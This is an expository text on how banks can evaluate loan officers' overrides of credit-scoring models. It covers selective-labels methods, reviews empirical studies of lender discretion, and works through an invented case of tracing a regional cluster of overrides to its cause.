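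The difference between the two groups does not measure the effect of lending less, because officers probably cut the loans they were most worried about. It would be fairer to compare the 70 with similar-sized loans to applicants who scored just above the cutoff. If smaller loans explain the good results, the bank could change its lending policy to offer low scorers smaller loans, but adding a new variable to the model would not help.

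The effect of monitoring is harder to separate out. An officer who phones before each payment date may prevent a default, or only postpone it by agreeing to a new repayment schedule. The officer who made the override has a reason to want it to succeed. The bank should therefore use one definition of default for all loans and count rescheduled debts the same way whoever manages the account.

### Waiting for repayment

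In 1997, the OCC said that new borrowers' creditworthiness normally takes up to 18 to 24 months to become apparent. For some small-business lending, it said that even a bank with many loans may need several quarters or years to see enough serious delinquencies to evaluate a model. Overrides are only a small fraction of a bank's loans, so evaluating them takes longer. The OCC estimated that a new model takes another 12 to 24 months to develop and validate, so a fact that officers notice today might not be included in the model for two and a half to four years.

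Banks are tempted to check the results sooner, which usually makes the overrides look better than they were. Suppose the bank checks the 190 loans at nine months and finds 4 defaults. Comparing these with the 23 that the model predicted would be a mistake, because the prediction covers two years. If only a third of defaults normally happen in the first nine months, the bank should have expected about 8 by then, and chance alone would produce 4 or fewer about one time in eight. Analysts avoid this mistake by comparing loans of the same age. This also matters when the bank made the loans over a whole year, because the oldest have had much more time to default.

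An early indicator, such as a payment 30 days late in the first six months, occurs sooner and more often than default. Researchers also use short horizons. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) counts defaults within five months on personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. By then, 2.0 percent of the funded loans had defaulted.

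The bank can use ordinary loans to measure how well an early indicator predicts default, but the relationship may not hold for overrides. A borrower who got her loan because of her savings can use them to make payments for a year after her income stops, so her early record would look perfect whether or not the officer was right to approve the loan. Early payments are therefore close to useless for testing overrides based on savings, but an officer who relied on a new contract may find out within weeks whether the contract was real.

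Loans made in the same year also face the same economic conditions. The OCC wanted banks that had built small-business models in prosperous times to retest them in a declining business environment. The same caution applies to officers' judgement, because a business with a loyal owner and thin reserves may do well until the first recession.

### Declined applicants have no repayment record

Suppose the small-business officers also declined 100 applicants who scored above the cutoff, and the model had given them an average default probability of 5 percent. As a group, these high-side overrides saved the bank money only if more than 8 percent of the applicants would have defaulted. The bank can't observe their default rate because it didn't lend to them.

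This is the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues described using bail decisions in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A court learns whether a defendant misses a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant, so judges' choices determine which outcomes can be observed. A model trained on such data learns the risk among the people selected, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, and this can differ from the risk among everyone who applied. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), researchers have found that testing a credit model only on approved applicants systematically misstates its accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole.

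More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. In an example from *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026), outcomes are visible for only a quarter of a population, and two models have the same record of errors on that quarter. Depending on the hidden outcomes, either model could have much larger losses than the other among its worst cases. The bank needs outcomes from another source or an assumption about the missing ones.

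### Loans from other lenders

Many declined applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau may record how they repay. Suppose bureau files show that 60 of the 100 declined businesses got a similar loan from another lender within three months, and that 6 of those 60 defaulted. Their 10 percent default rate suggests the officers were right to decline them, although the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 20 percent.

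The bank can treat this as the answer for all 100 only if it assumes that the 40 who found no loan would have repaid about as well as the 60 who did. This is doubtful because another lender chose the 60 and may have turned away the riskiest of the other 40. Without the assumption, the default rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 6 to 46 percent. The bank also has to assume that the other lender's loans resembled its own. A business that defaulted on a loan at 25 percent interest might have repaid a cheaper one.

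### Inferring how declined applicants would have repaid

Reject inference is the statistical estimation of how declined applicants would have performed. In its simplest form, an analyst scores them with a model built on approved borrowers. *AI-BAAM* (2025), which builds a credit model for small firms in Malaysia from their bank statements, did this with 264 rejected applicants. The model classified 256 of them as high risk, 8 as medium risk and none as low risk. *AI-BAAM* treats this as a sign that the rejections rested on genuine credit risk. But there are no observed repayment outcomes for these applicants, so the result shows only that the model agrees with the past decisions.

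For high-side overrides, the same procedure would always make the officers look wrong. They declined applicants whom the model had scored as safe, and a similar model would score those applicants as safe too.

Better methods make their assumptions explicit. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains an exact answer under two conditions. The first is that outcomes are missing at random, which here means that approved and declined applicants with the same recorded characteristics are equally risky. The second is overlap, which means that some applicants of every recorded type got loans. An informational override breaks the first condition because the officer acted on a fact outside the model's data. A policy override can break the second, because a bank that declines everyone with a recent bankruptcy has no similar borrowers to compare them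 with.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes filling in some of the missing outcomes using cases on which experts nearly always agree. This makes sense if a bank already trusts its officers' shared judgement, but the bank can't use the filled-in outcomes to test that judgement, because officers who agree may all be making the same mistake.

A different approach relies on a shadow variable, which predicts repayment but has no further connection with the bank's decision once the analyst allows for repayment and the other recorded facts. Its distribution among approved and declined applicants then gives information about the missing outcomes. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and found no usable shadow variable in it. A second, much larger application had none either. The reason, which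 applies to most banks, is that a lender that selects borrowers well will use any characteristic it knows to be predictive, and a characteristic used in the decision cannot be a shadow variable. Bücker also shows that if the variable predicts repayment only weakly, a very wide range of answers fits the data.

### Approving some declined applicants at random

A bank could approve a random sample of the applicants whom officers want to decline, and then track how the loans perform. This remedy needs the weakest assumptions of all, but the selection has to be random and staff have to treat these borrowers like any others. An officer who knows that a loan he wanted to decline is part of the test might monitor it more closely than other loans, or less closely.

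The obstacles are the cost and the small number of overrides. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the true default rate is 8 percent rather than the model's 5 percent, the bank would need about 480 loans. With 100 high-side overrides a year, that would take nearly five years even if the bank approved every one. If the officers were right and these applicants defaulted at 12 percent, the bank would lose an average of about $1,000 per loan, or $480,000 in total. Smaller loans would reduce the cost but also change the risk the bank is trying to measure. Random approvals are more practical in the referral band, where the bank has more applicants and expects to lose less on each.

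There is also a theoretical argument for taking some of these losses. A lender that stops approving a certain kind of applicant after a few bad loans will never find out whether it was just unlucky. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) analyses a simplified version of this choice and finds that the policies with the best long-run average result always keep some chance of acceptance, whatever the results so far.

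### Comparing lenient and strict officers

A bank already has something like an experiment if its officers receive similar applicants but approve different shares of them. Suppose a central office assigns files in rotation, and two officers each get 1,000 applicants above the cutoff. The lenient officer approves 950, of whom 42 default. The strict officer approves 850, of whom 30 default. The lenient officer's 100 extra approvals came with 12 extra defaults, so applicants whom only the lenient officer would approve seem to default at a rate of about 12 percent. That is above the break-even rate, so the strict officer was apparently right to decline such applicants.

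*Leniency Designs* (2025), a manual for this method, requires that files be assigned to officers at random and that the assignment affect outcomes only through the approval decision. Banks often violate both conditions. Managers give difficult files to experienced officers, and the officer who approves a loan may also set its terms and manage the account. A bank can check the assignment by comparing scores across officers' caseloads, but files with equal scores may still differ in other ways.

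The 12 percent figure also assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict officer approves. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail judges, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) point out that a similar assumption amounts to assuming that all the judges are equally skilled. If the lenient officer is also worse at assessing businesses, some of the 12 extra defaults came from poor choices among the other 850 loans.

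Lakkaraju and colleagues, and Kleinberg and colleagues in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), used differences in leniency to compare people with an algorithm. In the lending example, the analyst starts with the lenient officer's 950 loans and removes the 100 with the lowest scores. The remaining 850 indicate how the model would have done at the strict officer's approval rate. If 35 of them defaulted, compared with 30 for the strict officer, the strict officer chose whom to decline better than the model would have. The comparison holds the approval rate equal because an officer can reduce defaults just by declining more people.

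It is still unknown how many of the 50 applicants declined by the lenient officer would have defaulted, and the model would probably have approved some of them. Rambachan and colleagues note that this kind of comparison produces a single value from a range of possible ones. Angelova and colleagues estimate the missing default rate by extrapolation. For the two loan officers, the default rate rises from 3.5 percent when they approve 85 percent of applicants to 4.4 percent when they approve 95 percent. Extending that line to an officer who approves everyone gives 4.9 percent, which implies that about 13 percent of the 50 would have defaulted. This estimate depends on the line staying straight above a 95 percent approval rate. In the city they studied, Angelova and colleagues found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. They got similar results when they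 replaced part of the extrapolation with bounds.

Sample size is also a serious limit. With 1,000 files per officer, the interval around the 12 percent runs from below zero to 28 percent. With 10,000 files in each group and the same rates, it would still run from 7 to 17 percent and include the break-even rate. A bank can pool many officers to get more files, but each officer's measured leniency then depends partly on the decisions under study, which biases the usual calculation. *Leniency Designs* recommends an estimator that corrects for this by excluding each file from the leniency measure applied to it. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), which gives lending as one of its examples, works out what assumptions would let differences between decision-makers give an exact answer and calls them overly strong.

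### Bounds on the missing outcomes

If a bank can't defend any assumption that gives an exact answer, it can calculate a range from a weaker one. Rambachan and colleagues assume a limit on how much riskier unfunded applicants may be than funded applicants with the same recorded characteristics. Suppose the bank assumes that its 100 declined businesses were at least as risky as similar approved ones, and at most twice as risky. If the model's 5 percent default prediction is accurate for the approved ones, between 5 and 10 percent of the declined businesses would have defaulted. The 8 percent break-even rate lies inside that range, so the bank can't tell whether the declines saved money.

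By this calculation, the declines saved the bank money only if the applicants were at least 1.6 times as risky as their records suggested. There is some evidence that this is plausible. Borrowers approved through low-side overrides defaulted about half as often as predicted, so the facts officers notice can change a risk estimate by a factor of two. But bad news about an applicant, such as a lawsuit or a lost customer, may be more or less informative than the good news behind an approval.

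Even moderate limits on how risky unfunded applicants are assumed to be can leave a wide range of possible results. The Australian data covered 372,346 applications, of which the bank funded about a third. Rambachan and colleagues measured the chance that a credit score rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. That chance was 0.637 among funded loans. When they allowed unfunded applicants to be up to 1.5 times as risky as their records suggested, the figure for all applicants could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705.

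A bank can narrow its range by recovering some of the missing outcomes, for instance by buying bureau files on selected applicants. Mansouri derives a rule for selecting them, which puts first the cases that remove the most uncertainty per dollar. These are the cases where the probability of default has a wide range of possible values and where a default would greatly change the losses under study. Mansouri tested the rule by hiding known repayment outcomes and then recovering about 16 percent of them. Selecting by the rule removed a median of 61 percent of the uncertainty, compared with 16 percent for random selection.

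## What studies of lenders' discretion have found

A single bank rarely makes enough overrides to test its officers' judgement precisely, so researchers have used records from larger lenders or from many lenders. They found that discretion improved lending in some settings and made it worse in others. The differences suggest when an override is likely to be informative.

### German consumer loans

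Steffen, Puri and Rocholl (2012) studied German consumer loans in *Rules Versus Discretion in Bank Lending Decisions* and found that officers used discretion widely, especially for existing customers and people of medium credit quality. Overrides made up more than 16 percent of the loans the banks approved. Because this is a share of approved loans, a bank can't compare it with its own low-side override rate.

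When judging customers with no credit history, such as younger people, the officers relied mainly on soft information (impressions and facts that don't fit the fields of a form). For customers with a credit history, they relied mainly on hard information, which a model developer can test using the bank's existing data.

Steffen and colleagues found no evidence that loans approved by discretion performed differently from other loans. If the other borrowers had better scores, this suggests the officers picked people who were safer than their scores implied, but if the scores were similar, the officers did no better than the model. There may also have been a difference that went undetected because it was small or the data were noisy.

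Some of what officers know about existing customers is already in the bank's account records. In *What do a million observations have to say about loan defaults?*, Puri, Rocholl and Steffen (2017) examined more than a million loans by 296 German banks and linked default rates to many aspects of the customer's relationship with the bank. They suggest that a bank ask new customers to open a savings or checking account, which it can observe for some time before deciding on a loan. Loans made this way defaulted less often. This may be partly because people who urgently need money will probably go to another lender instead of waiting. Still, a bank whose officers keep overriding the model for familiar customers should check whether account data would provide the same information.

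### Overruled rejections in Spain

The Spanish evidence is much less favourable to loan officers. In *Gender and Credit Risk*, Reynal-Querol and Montalvo (2020) obtained 422,302 applications for mortgages and personal loans, made between 2000 and 2013 to several lenders that merged into one large bank. A central committee decided about 40,000 of the applications because the amounts were large, and branch officers decided the rest.

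An officer who entered an application saw both a risk score and a recommendation. The recommendation applied the bank's credit policies, so a mortgage for more than 90 percent of a home's value could get a negative recommendation despite a good score. The Spanish figures therefore include both policy exceptions and overrides of the model, although poor scores and negative recommendations usually occurred together.

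Under the bank's rules, officers were supposed to decline applications with a negative recommendation, but could approve them "in exceptional cases" if they explained why. In practice, officers approved 77 percent of these applications. Male officers approved them more often than female officers did.

| Recommendation | Approved by women | Approved by men |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 99% | 99% |
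| Positive | 98% | 98% |
| Neutral | 94% | 96% |
| Negative | 70% | 85% |
| Very negative | 59% | 67% |

Officers chose their explanation from 34 standard reasons. The most common, at 37 percent, was that the applicant was likely to bring the bank future business, which makes someone a desirable customer but doesn't show that they will repay. Another 21 percent cited a positive credit history with the bank. Some officers approved people who were on a register of bad debtors, on the grounds that the problem had since been resolved.

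Reynal-Querol and Montalvo counted a loan as delinquent if the borrower ever fell more than 90 days behind, which happened to 12 percent of loans. Among loans with the same risk score, delinquency rose steadily as the recommendation worsened. Whatever the officers knew about the applicants they approved did not make up for the problems the bank's policies had identified. The interest rate didn't compensate the bank either, because it hardly varied with risk.

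The difference between men and women shows roughly how bad the additional approvals were. The two groups handled applications with almost identical scores and recommendations. Before 2009, women approved 65 percent of applications with a negative recommendation and men approved 81 percent, and the men's loans had a delinquency rate 4.1 percentage points higher. If men approved the same 65 of every 100 such applicants as women, plus 16 more, those 16 would need a delinquency rate about 21 points above that of the other 65 to raise the men's average by 4.1 points.

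That figure is probably too high. Men's loans also did 1 point worse when the recommendation was positive, even though both men and women approved almost all of those applications. So men may have been slightly worse at choosing or following up borrowers in general, in which case the additional approvals would explain only part of the 4.1 points.

In 2008 the bank banned branches from approving any application with a negative recommendation. For the years after the ban, Reynal-Querol and Montalvo found no statistically significant difference between men's and women's delinquency rates, which fits their view that overrides had caused much of the gap. But the bank also made far fewer loans after 2008 and cut the branches' authority in other ways at the same time, which weakens this evidence. For mortgages to foreigners, the estimated gap was still 5 points, but there were too few loans to rule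 out chance.

Women overrode the model less often, and senior risk managers told the researchers that a bad loan made against its recommendation did more damage to a woman's career than to a man's. The employment records support this. Among officers with 4 percent of their loans delinquent, men were 16 percent less likely than women to face demotion or dismissal. An officer who expects a harsher penalty has reason to override only when she is fairly sure, so a low override rate may reflect fear of the consequences more than trust in the model.

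### A randomised experiment with suppliers

Lenders that allow a lot of discretion also tend to differ from other lenders in their staff, pay and customers, so it is hard to isolate the effect of discretion using ordinary records. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) avoided this problem by randomly choosing which lenders could adjust a model's output.

The 428 lenders were suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets other companies pay for goods after delivery. Suppliers usually charge no interest on it, but they lose money if the customer doesn't pay. All the suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a company that pools its members' payment records and combines them with credit bureau data, financial statements and other sources. Credit2B's neural network, a type of machine-learning model, predicts whether each customer will pay on time and scores the customer from 0 to 100.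 To recommend a credit line, Credit2B estimates the most a supplier might lend, given its volume of trade with the customer, and reduces that amount according to the score.

On November 30, 2018, about half of the suppliers received a slider on the page for each customer. The slider started at the recommended credit line, and suppliers could move it right to lend more or left to lend less. Credit2B told them to use it if they had proprietary information about the customer. The other suppliers saw the same page as before, and neither group knew it was part of an experiment.

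The researchers compared the change in each group. If late payments had fallen by 5 points among suppliers with the slider and by 2 points among the others, they would have attributed 3 points to the slider. This comparison removes the effect of anything that happened to both groups, such as a seasonal rise in sales.

The suppliers without the slider could still depart from the model. Before the experiment, suppliers in both groups lent amounts that differed from the recommendations by about 51 percent on average. The slider made departures easier because it changed the figure in the credit report, which many suppliers needed for internal approval. After its release, the average departure grew by about 18 percentage points more in the slider group than in the other group. So the experiment compares more discretion with less, and can't show how a model would perform without human involvement.

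Credit2B's system did not save the slider settings, so the researchers had to infer them from the amounts lent. The main gap in the study is what the suppliers knew, which a log of each adjustment and its reason would have shown.

The suppliers moved credit between customers without detectably increasing their total lending. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and shifted some credit from the highest-scoring customers to lower-scoring ones. This avoids two common problems in judging overrides. A supplier couldn't get better results simply by lending less, and customers whose credit lines were cut usually still owed something, so the researchers could see whether they paid.

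Costello and colleagues tracked repayment in January and February 2019. The share of current debt that became 1 to 30 days late fell 13 percent more in the slider group than in the other group. Suppliers with the slider also sent fewer debts to collection agencies. Their customers' average score from Experian, a credit bureau that did not use Credit2B's lending data, rose 2 to 3 points more on a 100-point scale.

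The improvement came almost entirely from private companies with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. The slider made no detectable difference to repayment by private companies with such accounts or by publicly listed companies, though the sample included few listed companies. The researchers conclude that the model already used the information available about more visible companies, so people had little to add.

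A simpler explanation for part of this is that the slider group departed further from the model only for private companies without social media. For those with accounts, suppliers with the slider changed their lending about as much as suppliers without it, so there was little extra discretion to test. The result suggests that suppliers could tell which customers they had something to add about, but it doesn't show that discretion would have failed elsewhere.

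The adjustments also varied greatly between suppliers. When several lent to the same customer in the same month, the spread of their adjustments was more than three times the average adjustment. If they had been reacting to one public fact that the model had missed, they would have made similar adjustments. Each supplier may have known something different, although some of the spread could equally be noise. Developers would struggle to build either kind of variation into a shared model.

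The slider made repayment worse among customers with many competing suppliers. These customers' Experian scores fell by 1.2 points relative to those of similar customers at suppliers without the slider. But orders at the suppliers with the slider rose by 68 percent more than at the others. Some suppliers may have knowingly accepted slower payment to win sales. If so, a test based only on late payment would count a profitable decision as an error. The order figures cover each supplier as a whole, so they can't be used to check whether the extra orders came from the riskier customers.

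The outcome measures are the experiment's weakest part. A bill paid three weeks late is much less severe than a default, and two months is too short to see many serious losses. The suppliers may also have watched some customers more closely after raising their credit lines. The researchers asked a selected group of suppliers about changes in staffing and pay, and the seven that replied reported none.

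The results by type of customer also need some caution, because the researchers did not register in advance which types they would compare. They later had an algorithm search for the relevant groups, and it also picked out private companies with little social media presence. But it searched for groups where suppliers departed furthest from the model, not groups where repayment improved. The paper discloses that Costello served on Credit2B's advisory board.

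### Overrides that an algorithm can predict

If an override rests on knowledge only the manager has, an algorithm shouldn't be able to predict it from the bank's data. *Managers versus Machines* tests this on 37,449 ratings that a large US bank gave 4,414 companies between 2010 and 2018. The bank's scorecard rated each company from 1 (safest) to 15 (riskiest), and a manager then set the final rating. Managers changed about 45 percent of the scorecard's ratings, and more than 60 percent of those changes were to a riskier rating. Managers may have been cautious because the bank judged them by how much risk it took on rather than by how much they lent.

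The most accurate algorithm was a random forest, which builds hundreds of decision trees on random samples of the data and uses their most common prediction. Its inputs were the scorecard's rating, the company's finances, its industry, and graded answers to questions such as how the company's management had responded to a downturn. It predicted the manager's final rating exactly in 96 percent of cases. The scorecard's own rating matched the manager's in only 55 percent, so the algorithm correctly predicted most of the ratings managers chose when they disagreed with the scorecard.

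The 96 percent may not hold for new customers. The researchers tested the algorithm by dividing the ratings into five parts and predicting each part after training it on the other four. The average company had more than eight ratings, and some had over 50. *Managers versus Machines* doesn't report whether all of a company's ratings were kept in the same part. If they weren't, the algorithm could have recognised a company by its size and finances and repeated a rating from its training data.

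Even so, a predictable override can contain information missing from the scorecard. Suppose managers always move restaurants from a rating of 9 to 11, so that an algorithm soon learns to predict the change perfectly. If restaurants rated 9 by the scorecard default as often as other companies rated 11, the managers know something about restaurants that the scorecard leaves out. If those restaurants default only as often as other companies rated 9, the managers share a mistaken belief, and an algorithm trained to copy them would repeat the mistake.

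The study leaves out defaults, the only evidence that could show whether the managers' changes reflected knowledge or a shared mistake. There were just 359 defaults, less than 1 percent of the ratings, and the bank often renegotiated loans before they defaulted. The paper suggests that a bank could process loans faster and more cheaply without managers, "with very comparable results". The ratings would be comparable, but nobody knows whether the managers' changes made them better or worse.

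The high accuracy does help a developer, because it means that most of the reasons for these overrides are in data the bank already keeps. Much of this information seems to be in the financial figures. Adding the industry, the graded answers and other descriptive facts to the scorecard's rating and the company's finances raised accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. The scorecard's developers had set its weights using other datasets, so managers may have been correcting those weights for this bank's customers. Any private knowledge the managers used is more likely to be among the 4 percent of ratings that the algorithm got wrong, along with their slips and inconsistencies.

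The study attributes many of the algorithm's errors to a small number of unusual managers. Of the 328 managers it tested, 14 gave ratings that were significantly harder to predict than average at the 5 percent level. Chance alone would produce about 16 such results, so this is weak evidence that any particular manager was unusual. The study found a clearer change over time, with the algorithm's accuracy rising from 91 percent for ratings made in 2010 to 96 percent for those made in 2018, either because managers came to rely more on the scorecard or because the scorecard improved.

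### Bail judges and lenders

The strongest result against human overrides comes from a study of bail decisions, not lending. Angelova and colleagues found that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm they overrode. Applying this result to lenders requires an argument that bail and lending decisions are alike.

In *Unequal Uncertainty*, a study of UK discrimination law, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) treat consumer lending and assessing the risk of reoffending as parallel cases in which a person decides with a model's help. They question the common assumption that people should decide alone when the model is uncertain, pointing out that the person can't see the future any better than the model can. Their lending example is hypothetical, though, so it adds no evidence on how well lenders judge borrowers.

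A lender may still have better information about the present. A judge often sees a defendant only at a short hearing, while the suppliers in the slider experiment had traded with their customers for about ten years on average. Lenders can also change the amount they lend, and they may accept extra risk for extra profit. However, they may have sales targets, which judges don't. In the bail study, about a tenth of the judges did no worse than the algorithm. That is a good reason for a bank to test its officers individually, but the bank can't use that figure to predict what share of them will pass.

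### When discretion added information

Discretion improved repayment most clearly when the lender could learn facts that were missing from the model's data. A model has little data on a private company with no public accounts and no social media, but the company's supplier sees its orders and talks to its staff. The slider group also departed further from the model for new customers than for old ones. Suppliers told the researchers that they investigate new customers thoroughly, when the model has few past transactions to use. By contrast, many Spanish officers cited the applicant's history with the bank. The score probably already included that history, so an officer who raised his opinion of an applicant because of it would be counting it twice.

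The person using discretion also has to be trying to predict repayment. Future business was the leading reason for overrides in Spain, and competition for customers worsened repayment in the slider experiment. Pay can also give officers a different goal. Agarwal and Ben-David (2013) found in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* that small-business officers whose pay depended on loan volume used more discretion, but their risk assessments didn't predict default. Removing discretion does not necessarily solve this problem. Berg, Puri and Rocholl found that officers with volume incentives re-entered applicants' information until the score passed the cutoff.

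A limit on total lending may also help. The suppliers had roughly fixed amounts to lend, so giving one customer more credit meant giving another less, and they had to decide which of the two the model had misjudged. The Spanish officers could approve an applicant without declining another, and their bonus scheme rewarded the number of loans. None of these studies varied only the limit, so its effect is a conjecture. A bank could test it by allowing randomly chosen branches a fixed number of low-side overrides each month and comparing the performance of those loans with that of low-side overrides at other branches.

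## Tracing a cluster of overrides to its cause and revising policy

One region approved 110 of the 200 small businesses that scored below the cutoff. After allowing for how close those businesses came to the cutoff, the bank still has 33 approvals to explain. The region's officers may have information the model lacks, or the fault may lie in the data, the rules or the officers themselves. Each cause calls for a different response, so the bank should find the cause before it changes anything. But the OCC warned in 1997 that banks may struggle to tell a fault in the model from the effect of a change in their own strategy.

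### Nine possible causes

| Possible cause | Direction and reason codes | Timing and officers | Repayment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information the model lacks | Usually one direction; one specific fact recurs | Steady; many officers | Low-side overrides beat the score's prediction | Underwriters elsewhere decide the same files with and without that fact |
| Changed applicants | Either direction; mixed codes | Starts when the mix shifts; all officers | Predictions fail for the new kind of applicant, overridden or not | Compare applicants with those in the model's development data |
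| Wrong or stale data | Either direction; codes cite corrections | Starts with a system change; everyone using that data | Matches the corrected score | Recalculate scores from original documents |
| Cutoff too high or too low | Low-side if too high, high-side if too low; mixed codes | Starts when the cutoff or lending costs change; all officers | Predictions are accurate, but loans at the cutoff don't break even or earn more than that | Compare default rates near the cutoff with the break-even rate |
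| Outdated policy rule | Mostly high-side; codes cite one rule | Starts when the market changes; all officers | Loans that break the rule repay as well as others with equal scores | Compare loans that break and obey the rule, score by score |
| New product outside the model's scope | Either direction; codes cite product features | Starts at the launch; staff who sell it | Predictions fail for that product only | Compare products within each score band |
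| One officer or branch | One direction; vague codes | Follows one person's working dates | Often no better than the score predicted | Others decide the same files without seeing the first decision |
| Sales pressure | Low-side; codes cite future business | Rises before target dates; everyone with a target | Worst just before target dates | Compare staff with and without targets |
| Unequal treatment | Low-side for one group, high-side for another | Any timing; one officer or many | Often worse in the favoured group | Compare protected groups with similar scores and facts |

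A cluster of overrides can have more than one cause. An officer who is short of a sales target may choose whichever reason code sounds most like inside knowledge, so the bank should also check dates, repayment records and other people's assessments of the same file, which are harder for the officer to influence.

A change in applicants is easy to mistake for a failing model. The FDIC mentions a common measure of such changes, the population stability index. Analysts usually calculate it by dividing applicants into score bands and adding up, over all the bands:

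(current share − original share) × ln(current share ÷ original share)

Suppose 20, 30 and 50 percent of applicants fell into the low, middle and high bands when developers built the model, and the shares are now 30, 35 and 35 percent. The population stability index is about 0.10. By convention, analysts start paying attention at 0.1 and treat anything above 0.25 as a major shift.

A high index shows that different people are applying, but the model may still score them correctly. The OCC described marketing campaigns that lost far more than the bank had forecast because too many of the customers who accepted came from the weaker end of the approved range. Borrowers in each score band still repaid almost exactly as the model predicted. Default rates by score band would have shown the bank that the model was fine and that its forecast of who would respond was wrong.

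A model can make real errors when a bank applies it to a new product. The OCC gave the example of a bank scoring applicants for $1 million loans with a model built for business loans under $250,000. The OCC accepted that a bank entering a new market may have to use an existing model temporarily, but wanted the bank to check the model's validity before the launch or soon after, for instance within three months.

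### Narrowing the list for one region

The bank uses the same model, cutoff and policy rules in every region, so they can explain why one region approves so many more low-scoring applicants only if something about that region gives them a greater effect there. The bank's records show no new product or data supplier that year. All regions have the same sales targets, and the region's approvals don't rise before the targets fall due.

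To check the data, an analyst recalculates the scores of the 110 approved businesses from their original documents. The OCC separates significant scoring errors, which affect the decision, from minor ones, which don't. If the analyst finds 14 errors but only 3 lift a business over the cutoff, bad data explains little of the excess.

The bank still has to check for unequal treatment, whatever else it finds, because officers can apply a good reason to some groups and overlook it for others. If that check finds nothing, the remaining possible causes are something the model gets wrong about the region's businesses and something about the people making the decisions.

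The next table gives two invented versions of the evidence. Both fit the bank's totals of 110 approvals in the region and 11 defaults among the 190 overrides across all regions.

| Evidence | Seasonal income | Lenient branch |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals by branch | Five branches each approved 20 to 24 of 40 | One branch approved 60 of 70; the other four approved 50 of 130 |
| Approvals expected from the scores | About 15 at each branch | 26 at the one branch; 51 at the other four |
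| Reason codes | 75 overrides cite seasonal income | "Other" for 41 of the branch's 60 |
| Timing | Mostly January to April | All year, except during one underwriter's leave |
| Thirty approved files, decided again elsewhere | 24 approvals | 11 approvals |
| Defaults | 4 of the region's 110, against 13 predicted | 7 of the branch's 60, against 7 predicted |

### When the model misreads seasonal income

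In the seasonal version, the region is a stretch of coast where campsites, hotels and boat-hire firms earn most of their money in summer. The model uses a business's average monthly income over the three months before it applies. A campsite might take in $240,000 a year, $180,000 of it from June through August, for a true average of $20,000 a month. The model would use $60,000 a month if the campsite applied in September and almost nothing if it applied in March.

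Seasonal businesses account for all of the excess approvals. They made up 90 of the region's 200 low-scoring applicants, and officers approved 75 of them, compared with about 40 if they had followed the other regions' practice. Officers approved 35 of the remaining 110 applicants, close to the expected 37. Only 2 of the 75 approved seasonal businesses defaulted, although the model predicted 9. If the model were right, a result that good would occur by chance about one time in 230.

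The bank can also test the explanation without using overrides. If the model understates seasonal income in March, it must overstate it in September. Campsites that apply in the autumn should then get scores that are too high and default more often than the model expects. Officers would not have flagged these loans, because applicants don't complain when they are approved. If the bank finds the extra defaults, officer leniency can't be the reason, because the system approved the loans automatically. Ski lodges in another region should show the same errors at the opposite time of year.

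The bank can fix this by asking every small business for twelve months of bank statements and having underwriters use the yearly average. It should also send seasonal businesses to an underwriter if they score a little below the cutoff in the off season or a little above it just after the busy season. Developers can then test the yearly average as a variable for the model. Lowering the cutoff for the region would be a poor substitute because it would admit low-scoring businesses with no seasonal income and would not correct the autumn errors.

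### When one branch is lenient

In the other version, one underwriter decided 62 of the branch's 70 low-scoring applications and approved 57 of them. A colleague who covered for her during her leave approved 3 of the other 8. Eight files are too few to show much, but when underwriters elsewhere reviewed 30 of the files she had approved, without seeing her decision, they approved only 11.

That review could be unfair to her. The reviewers saw only what was in the file, so if she had visited the businesses and never written down what she learned, they would have mistaken her knowledge for leniency. Repayment is a check on this. Seven of the branch's 60 borrowers defaulted, the number the model predicted, so there is no sign that she picked out the safer ones.

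The defaults don't prove that the loans lost money. Even at the break-even default rate of 8 percent, 60 loans would have 7 or more defaults about one time in five. The case against the branch rests on several pieces of evidence that agree, any one of which would be weak alone.

The bank should require a second signature on the branch's low-side overrides and train the underwriter to record her reasons. It should also ask whether her manager has been pressing her to approve loans. It should leave other officers' authority unchanged, since the bank's other 130 overrides produced 4 defaults, compared with about 16 predicted. It should not change the model either, because the model's predictions were right at this branch.

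European guidance allows for both versions. The European Banking Authority (EBA) sets supervisory standards for EU banks, including those that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Under its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017), a bank with a high number of overrides should improve the model, and a bank whose overrides significantly weaken the model's predictions should correct how staff use them. A bank that looked only at the region's 55 percent would start by working on the model in both cases.

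### Responses short of retraining

The OCC noted that moving the cutoff is the easiest adjustment. It suits a bank whose model is accurate but whose costs or risk appetite have changed. But lowering the cutoff in response to overrides is imprecise, because it also admits low scorers whom officers would have declined.

A bank can select borrowers better with two scores than with one. The OCC's card handbook has an illustrative table of 2,500 borrowers, with 100 in each combination of the bank's own score and a credit bureau score. With a cutoff of 200 on the bank's own score, 5.7 percent of the 1,500 approved borrowers fall behind. The rate is 10 or 11 percent among those who scored 200 to 219 but had a bureau score below 650. It is only 6 or 7 percent among those who scored 180 to 199, just below the cutoff, but had a bureau score of 700 or more. Each group has 200 borrowers, so rejecting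 the first and approving the second would lower the overall rate to 5.2 percent without reducing the number of loans.

Widening the referral band makes sense if underwriters can tell good applicants from bad ones at the same score, and if the reviews cost less than the profit they bring in. The bank's 190 small-business overrides earned a total profit of $105,000. If underwriters had to read all 1,000 low-scoring applications to find them, a cost of $105 per review would use up that profit.

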